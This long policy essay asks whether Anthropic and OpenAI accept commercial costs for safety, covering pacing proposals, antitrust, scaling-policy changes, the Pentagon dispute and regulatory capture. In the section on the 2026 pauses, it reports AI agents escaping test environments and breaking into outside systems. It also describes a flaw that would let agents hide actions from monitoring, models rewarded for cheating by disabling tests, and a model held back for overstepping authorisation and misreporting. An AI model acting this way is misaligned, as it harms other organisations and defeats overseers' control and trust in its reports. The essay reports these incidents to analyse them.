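Safety measures slow Anthropic relative to competitors that lack "similar constraints". This disadvantage would largely disappear if all developers adopted the same measures, which is the argument for slowing down together.

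### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. If that happened, a small lead might grow quickly, which would make every developer more reluctant to slow down first.

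The argument became more urgent in July, when about 1,200 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In this case, a developer that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that keep going.

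On 28 July, employees of the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

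The statement shows that many insiders would like slowing down to be possible, and thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But it commits neither the signatories nor their employers to anything. A company could endorse it sincerely and still release its next model as fast as possible, because the tools for slowing down did not exist yet and creating them was up to governments.

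Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He did not mean that they should stop training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What it would involve | Who has committed to it |
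|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic; OpenAI promised to match it |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies agree safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify them | Nobody |

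Anthropic committed to inspection but did not promise to slow down, and thezvi finds the same position in Anthropic's later prospectus. OpenAI promised no more than Anthropic did, and Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Musk nor Altman fully endorsed the plan.

Inspection could still make the later steps easier. It would raise what Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call trust, because a developer is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Under the race model, though, evaluators who confirm each company's progress might also show rivals how much risk they need to take to win. Evaluators could reduce that danger by reporting whether a company kept to a limit without publishing how capable its unreleased models are.

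The larger difficulty is that an agreement has to include the developers most likely to overtake its members. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If American companies stopped improving their models and the others continued at the same speed, the lead would disappear well before the year or two Amodei hopes for was over. A partial slowdown would shrink the lead more gradually, and Chinese developers might also slow down if they rely on copying American models. But the longer the slowdown lasts, the more it depends on agreement with China, and Amodei concedes that some steps may be much harder than others.

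### Why competition law is an obstacle

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement whose only purpose is to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. For other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason.

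*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court might view a joint slowdown as a limit on output. A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990, the Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to take poor defendants' cases until their fees rose.

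The legal risk of an agreement depends heavily on its wording and content. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow capability development with one to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but the companies would still be racing each other. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes joint research less risky for companies, but only partly protects pacing agreements.

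Amodei acknowledged the problem and suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing developers discuss joint limits on their pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the demand for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that safety talks can go ahead without one. This is true of talks about test methods or recent accidents, but much less clearly true of an agreement on how fast each company may improve its models, which is the part that would slow the race.

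Critics have a sound economic reason to be suspicious. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, which it has to keep replacing. If all the leading developers released models half as often, each model could earn money for longer and each company could spend less on developing the next one. Customers would get fewer improvements and might pay higher prices. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would create a cartel that benefits Anthropic and other established companies. But Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power that make sense only if its sales grow quickly, so a long slowdown could hurt it badly.

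A cartel and a sincere safety agreement could contain the same promise to release models more slowly, but their other terms would differ. A safety agreement does not need to fix prices or divide customers between companies. It can let a developer release a model as soon as the model passes the required tests, and it can let new companies join on the same conditions as existing members.

Regulation would remove the need for a private agreement, because the government would set the limits. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule, even if it would restrict competition. Amodei says that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow the pace, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

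## What have the companies done when safety had a price?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened a safety commitment as it became more expensive, and each has also accepted losses to be cautious. These decisions show how the companies respond to commercial pressure, though a cautious choice is weak evidence of this if it was also the profitable one.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and the company promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years.

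The promise was large but vague. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power at the end of the four years, the pledged amount would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would receive each year.

Processors were scarce at the time, and any that the team used were unavailable for training or running products. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that it never came close to receiving 20%. By then, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Money may not have been the only cause, since Sutskever had voted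 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive during the board crisis of November 2023.

OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups, and Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That August, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company, although its 2023 announcement had promised it to the effort to align superintelligence. A company-wide commitment is much easier to meet, because it can include filters and training that the company's products need anyway.

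Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team received. If Fortune's account is right, the team asked for more than it got, and the company gave priority to other work. A few dozen researchers might not have had good uses for a fifth of the company's processors, but OpenAI chose that number itself, so the shortfall is hard to blame on an unreasonable outside demand.

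### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. The last version before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

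Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the safeguards the company thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still intends to take some measures whatever its rivals do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

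In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into a single year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

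Neither situation is likely to arise often. Leads at the frontier have lasted months at most, and one careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation applies.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on frontier models. In this view, society should be concerned with the total risk from all developers, and the old policy addressed only Anthropic's share.

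In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had expected to use that evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

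Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It said that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy, and it openly dropped its promise to pause. That is more honest than keeping a promise that no longer meant anything. But Anthropic had put ASL-3 in place at what it called a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so the promise ended before it could force a long and expensive halt.

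In an earlier, smaller example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that theft by a few employees added little. The reasoning is plausible, but the company changed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

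Critics disagree about how far Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might weaken key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If that is accurate, Anthropic gained trust from a stronger promise than the one it had written down.

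Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, was harsher, calling the new policy "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considered that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. He also reported a worry that other developers would ask why they should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

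That worry points to a weakness in Anthropic's argument. Any developer can say that its rivals would carry on without it, so if all of them accept the argument, none will ever stop. The argument is also stronger against a pause of several years than one of several weeks. Anthropic would lose little influence in a short pause, which might warn governments more clearly than another report would. The old policy made such a pause an obligation, while the new one leaves it to the judgement of Anthropic's leaders at the time.

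In place of the obligation, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and it will submit some of them to outside reviewers. METR (2026), which tests AI models, reviewed part of the first report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. For example, a survey of how staff used the models had too few participants and relied on estimates that people tend to get wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders publish this finding. But reviewers can only criticise the report, and an Anthropic official still decides whether to train or release the model.

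### The Pentagon's demand

Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic faced consequences for keeping a different limit. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the United States. These limits were already in Anthropic's terms, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* (2026), so the Pentagon was asking the company to drop existing restrictions.

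Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. The designation allows the government to bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work. One of the laws he used is traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

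Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March. In August she ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, and the First Amendment protects such criticism.

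In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the military considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

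Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of work the order covers, although the rest of the federal government may use it.

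The contract alone was a small loss, since its full value is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic far more, because a contractor that has to remove Claude from its military work might find it simpler to stop using it altogether. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that loss, but the company's rapid growth suggests it was bearable.

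Anthropic could not have known this in February, so the risk it accepted then is a better measure of how much it was willing to lose than what it eventually lost. The government could damage it in many ways, and a competitor was ready to take its place. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's statement and said the agreement contained similar limits.

Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States that weekend, and the refusal may have helped the company keep its researchers. The limits were narrow, since Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for nearly everything else. Even so, a company interested only in profit would probably have looked for a compromise once the government threatened its other customers.

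The case may make other developers less firm. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company could keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, developers that hold firm now risk a government penalty on top of the commercial pressure they already faced to give way.

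### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, a day before it found that its own models had broken into outside systems.

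Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but an outside testing company had left a connection open. In one of three incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then identified the target as real and stopped.

Anthropic also paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It suspended the riskier tasks for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect and block escape attempts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks remained suspended.

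Anthropic also disclosed how its own speed had contributed to the problem. By the spring, it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded the model for cheating, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Around the same time, it paused most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers, equal to about 3% of the staff it reported in September, to security, reliability and privacy work.

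Commercial and safety motives both supported the April freeze. A model that learns to cheat is dangerous and also a worse product, since it may report that it has repaired a program when it has only disabled the test. Anthropic suspects that the faults it missed contributed to the incidents in the summer. If so, Anthropic's haste harmed other people, and the company was slow to correct a problem even though it had good commercial reasons to do so.

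OpenAI paused more of its work, but for a shorter time. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI abandoned the research model.

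OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

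OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause and released a new one on 22 September. The pause therefore hurt it mainly by delaying future products. That delay could still have been expensive, because a developer pays for computing capacity even when it is idle. For example, Anthropic's computing contracts for the year after September 2026 come to about $1.3 billion a week. Leaving 15% of that capacity idle for a week would cost as much as the whole Pentagon contract was worth. A developer can reduce the loss by using the processors for customers or other research.

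OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model still in development. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done, Hindustan Times reported. These are serious dangers, but they are also defects that would drive customers away. Releasing the model after two months of damaging incidents would also have risked OpenAI's reputation. The decision therefore seems sensible even for a company concerned only with long-term profits.

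### How voluntary the sacrifices were

The US government, not the companies, imposed some of the restrictions in 2026. It restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 until 30 June and limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The sales that the two companies lost as a result are therefore not evidence that they were willing to make sacrifices for safety.

The companies made the decisions in the table themselves, though under very different kinds of pressure.

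| Decision | Pressure on the company | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | The government pressed it to give way | A $200 million contract, plus an unknown amount of contractors' business |
| Anthropic suspends tests and risky training | Its models had entered three organisations' systems | Several weeks without part of its training |
| OpenAI suspends frontier training | Its agents had breached many systems, including Australian government websites | 11 days of training and one abandoned model |
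| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The same incidents, and likely complaints from customers | Sales of one model for an unknown period |

The Pentagon dispute differs from the other three because outside pressure favoured the less cautious choice. After the incidents, regulators, customers and the owners of the damaged systems all had reasons to want the companies to stop. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each could sue or create bad publicity. Continuing as before might therefore have cost the companies more than a short pause.

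The pauses may still have been sincere, but they show that ordinary business pressures can lead a company to pause when harm is visible and the victims are organisations that can complain. Those pressures would work less well for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, which is the kind the pledge to pause was meant to address.

### What the companies spend on safety

Spending on safety is a more continuous measure than individual decisions, but the companies disclose very little about it. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of the computing power for its AI research comes from a sample week in July. That week may have been unusual, because the incidents and the follow-up work came late that month.

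The percentage covers only research, so it leaves out the computing power used to answer customers' requests. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety work would have received about 3% of the total. The percentage also leaves out salaries, which matter because some safety research needs many people but few processors. Reclassifying work that serves both safety and capability could also change the percentage a lot.

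Any dollar estimate is rough. Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes. If research took half of $7.3 billion and safety received 6% of that half, safety research used about $220 million of computing power in six months. That would be large by the standards of academic research but small compared with what the company spends on making its models more capable.

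Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety. A figure would show investors how much of their money goes to work that may never earn anything. It would also let critics compare the spending with the company's warnings, and let shareholders ask for cuts.

Other companies offer no directly comparable figure. OpenAI's 20% was a promise about future computing power, and the company has not reported how much it delivered. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had left in protest, told Fortune in August 2024 that, by his count, the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not regularly published the share of their computing power that goes to safety.

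In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is well below this, although it is a share of computing power rather than budget. The right share is debatable, because a lack of promising ideas or experienced people may limit good safety research. But a company that believed this could still fund outside researchers, and it would have a reason to publish its figures with that explanation.

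### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders mostly see the decisions that companies choose to disclose. A company has much more reason to announce a costly precaution than to announce that it shortened a test to meet a release date. The shortage of computing power for superalignment became public only after people left OpenAI. Some sacrifices also stay hidden. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed its April freeze at the time, and a company that quietly cancels a dangerous project may never mention it. Companies probably hide more failures than sacrifices, so the public record likely makes them look more careful than they are.

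A better reputation can also make up for lost sales. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.3% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, so the refusal would have made up for losing it if it raised other sales by that much for a year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution seemed intended to win over investors before the companies sold shares. Such a benefit does not prove that a company acted to get it, since the company could have acted on principle and still benefited.

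A company's decision is evidence of its priorities only if a company that put safety first would probably have acted differently from one that put profit first. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an observer initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to put safety or profit first. Suppose also that a company that puts safety first would hold back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 95% of the time, and one that puts profit first would do so 80% of the time. Seeing OpenAI hold back the model should then raise the observer's estimate of the chance that it puts safety first from 50% to only 54% (95 / (95 + 80)).

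The Pentagon refusal could change the estimate for Anthropic much more. If a company that puts safety first would refuse 80% of the time and one that puts profit first 30% of the time, the chance that Anthropic puts safety first would rise from 50% to 73%. The new scaling policy would lower that chance from 50% to 36% if a company that puts safety first would accept Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge half the time, and one that puts profit first would drop the pledge 90% of the time. Other probabilities would give other results, but choosing them requires estimating how a purely commercial company would have behaved.

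Real companies mix the two types, and the same leaders may resist pressure over weapons and give in to it over training. Companies with tens of billions of dollars can also afford the losses that outsiders can estimate, which range from a few days of training to a few hundred million dollars. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet disclosed holding back a model for many months solely because of a danger to the public, when the model worked well for customers and had caused no scandal. Such a delay could cost tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and their conduct so far is only weak evidence of whether either company would accept that loss.

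## Does the regulation they ask for favour themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask governments to regulate frontier AI, and some of the rules they support would hurt their competitors more than themselves. Both have also tried to soften rules that would have restricted them. Critics therefore accuse them of wanting either too much regulation or too little.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

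Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because a rule can earn each company millions of dollars while costing each customer only a few cents, so the companies pay for lobbyists and experts and the customers hardly notice. Regulators may also rely on the companies for technical information and for their next jobs. If capture explains what AI companies want, we would expect them to ask for licences that newcomers struggle to get and for a regulator that depends on the companies' expertise.

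Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a different mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a job that costs it $6. A new rule adds $1 to its cost and $3 to its rivals' costs, and the rivals' higher costs push the market price to $12. The developer now earns $5 per job instead of $4, so its total profit rises as long as it keeps more than 80% of its sales.

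Most AI safety rules work somewhat differently, because the cost of writing a safety framework or testing a model doesn't grow with each job. Such a cost is unlikely to raise prices directly, but it could discourage new developers. If compliance cost $30 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.04% of its revenue on it, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, while a developer with revenue of $600 million would spend 5%. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs should therefore oppose exemptions for smaller developers, or support limits on something that its rivals need and it doesn't.

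The economist Bruce Yandle named a third explanation "Bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. The two groups should disagree when a stricter law would serve the moral aim but hurt the commercial group. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from less competition as the bootleggers, though at Anthropic the same people could fill both roles.

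A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would support many of the same rules as one seeking a commercial advantage. It should also accept rules that burden it at least as much as they burden its rivals, and keep supporting them as they become stricter.

### The companies' positions

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who would mainly bear the cost | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Developers of the largest models | Models that cost up to $100 million to train |
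| California's SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it; wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance | Large frontier developers | Revenue up to $500 million, for the main duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Criticised the bill; welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Large frontier developers | Bill: up to $100 million spent on computing for training. Final law: revenue up to $500 million |
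| California's SB 813, with AB 1405 (signed in 2026) | None reported | Supported both | Auditors, and developers that choose an audit | Audits are voluntary |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | Opposes it without a rigorous federal law | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025; now wants mandatory national rules | People whom state laws would have protected better | Depends on the federal law |
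| Controls on exporting AI chips | Wants stricter controls | Supports controls on China but wants easier sales to allies | Chinese developers and American chipmakers | By type of chip and destination |
| Rules for open-weight models | Warned in 2023 against releasing much more capable ones | Suggested limits on Chinese models in 2025 | Developers and users of open-weight models | No general American restriction exists |

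SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit the theory of raising rivals' costs poorly. SB 53 requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Its main duties fall on Anthropic and a handful of similar companies, while most start-ups are exempt. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it, since the company had published a framework two years earlier and the law lets companies leave trade secrets out of what they publish. The law also added little to the costs of Anthropic's largest rivals, which had frameworks by then too.

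OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 is easier to explain commercially. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the laws set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors. They don't require a developer to hire one, but a developer that does may reduce its legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI therefore gained an option that could protect it in court. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even these voluntary measures because it feared separate Californian standards. OpenAI also took a risk, since state-approved auditors could later make compulsory audits easier to introduce. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster and raised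 the possibility of placing such auditors inside frontier companies.

Federal pre-emption would block state laws or replace them with national ones. A single set of rules is cheaper for any company that operates across the country, so both OpenAI and Anthropic would be likely to want it if they acted only on self-interest. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called a plan to block state AI laws "too blunt" that June, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*.

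By June 2026, Congress was considering a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). Anthropic also wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. This position could burden Anthropic, which would have to follow several states' laws if Congress did nothing.

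Chip export controls best fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. They make it harder for Chinese developers to train and run the cheap models that compete with Claude, and they may leave more processors for American buyers. Anthropic has campaigned for stricter controls since at least January 2025, arguing that authoritarian governments should not control the most powerful AI. It gave the same reason in September 2025 when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The export controls probably help Anthropic's business anyway, and the sales ban doesn't show whether Anthropic would support them if they hurt its business.

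Anthropic's view of regulators has changed. In 2024, it asked California to drop a proposed agency for frontier AI, partly because the agency would lack experience of developing such models. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency "with the authority to act". The timing fits two explanations. Capture theory would attribute the change to Anthropic's growth, since a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford to deal with such an agency. Anthropic's defenders could answer that its models had become more dangerous and the tests had improved.

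### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. It argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). The next day, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

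Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a longer reply. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

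Amodei's reply answers the charge about start-ups well. Thousands of start-ups build products on Claude, and the laws Anthropic supported affect almost none of them. But Anthropic could sell to start-ups and still want to hold back the few that train competing models, and Amodei says little about those. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence, since American states had considered hundreds of AI bills that year, many of them about subjects such as faked images and automated hiring. Anthropic had not formally endorsed SB 1047, and it had criticised the RAISE Act.

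Sacks repeated the charge on his podcast in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on the programme that Amodei had suggested Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker said he had heard this from people he trusted, and Amodei responded publicly. If Anthropic did expect such dominance, it would have less need for regulation to keep start-ups out.

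Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs, made the economic argument more carefully in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*. He argued that compliance costs, audits and licences favour companies with deep reserves, so strict regulation would be "less a brake than a moat" for Anthropic. He accepts that advanced AI carries risks, but objects that Anthropic's moral and commercial interests coincide too neatly. The economic argument is sound for licences and expensive audits that apply to everyone, but much weaker for the laws states have passed, because those laws have revenue thresholds.

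Advocates of open-weight models have a better case that such regulation favours the companies asking for it. A law that made every developer prevent misuse after release would look neutral but in practice ban powerful open models, because their developers can't supervise or recall them. Anthropic would gain from such a law, since it releases no weights and competition from open-weight models forces it to cut its prices. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people so that regulation would eliminate open models. Meta had its own commercial interest, because it had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

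SB 1047 came closest to confirming this fear. An early version required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, which is impossible once other people have copies of the weights. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act bans the release of weights. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* makes a related objection, that Anthropic's approach could reserve the best models for favoured companies and a few "government-anointed insiders". A rule that a government must approve each customer could do that, but a requirement to publish test results wouldn't.

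### The charge that they weaken the bills

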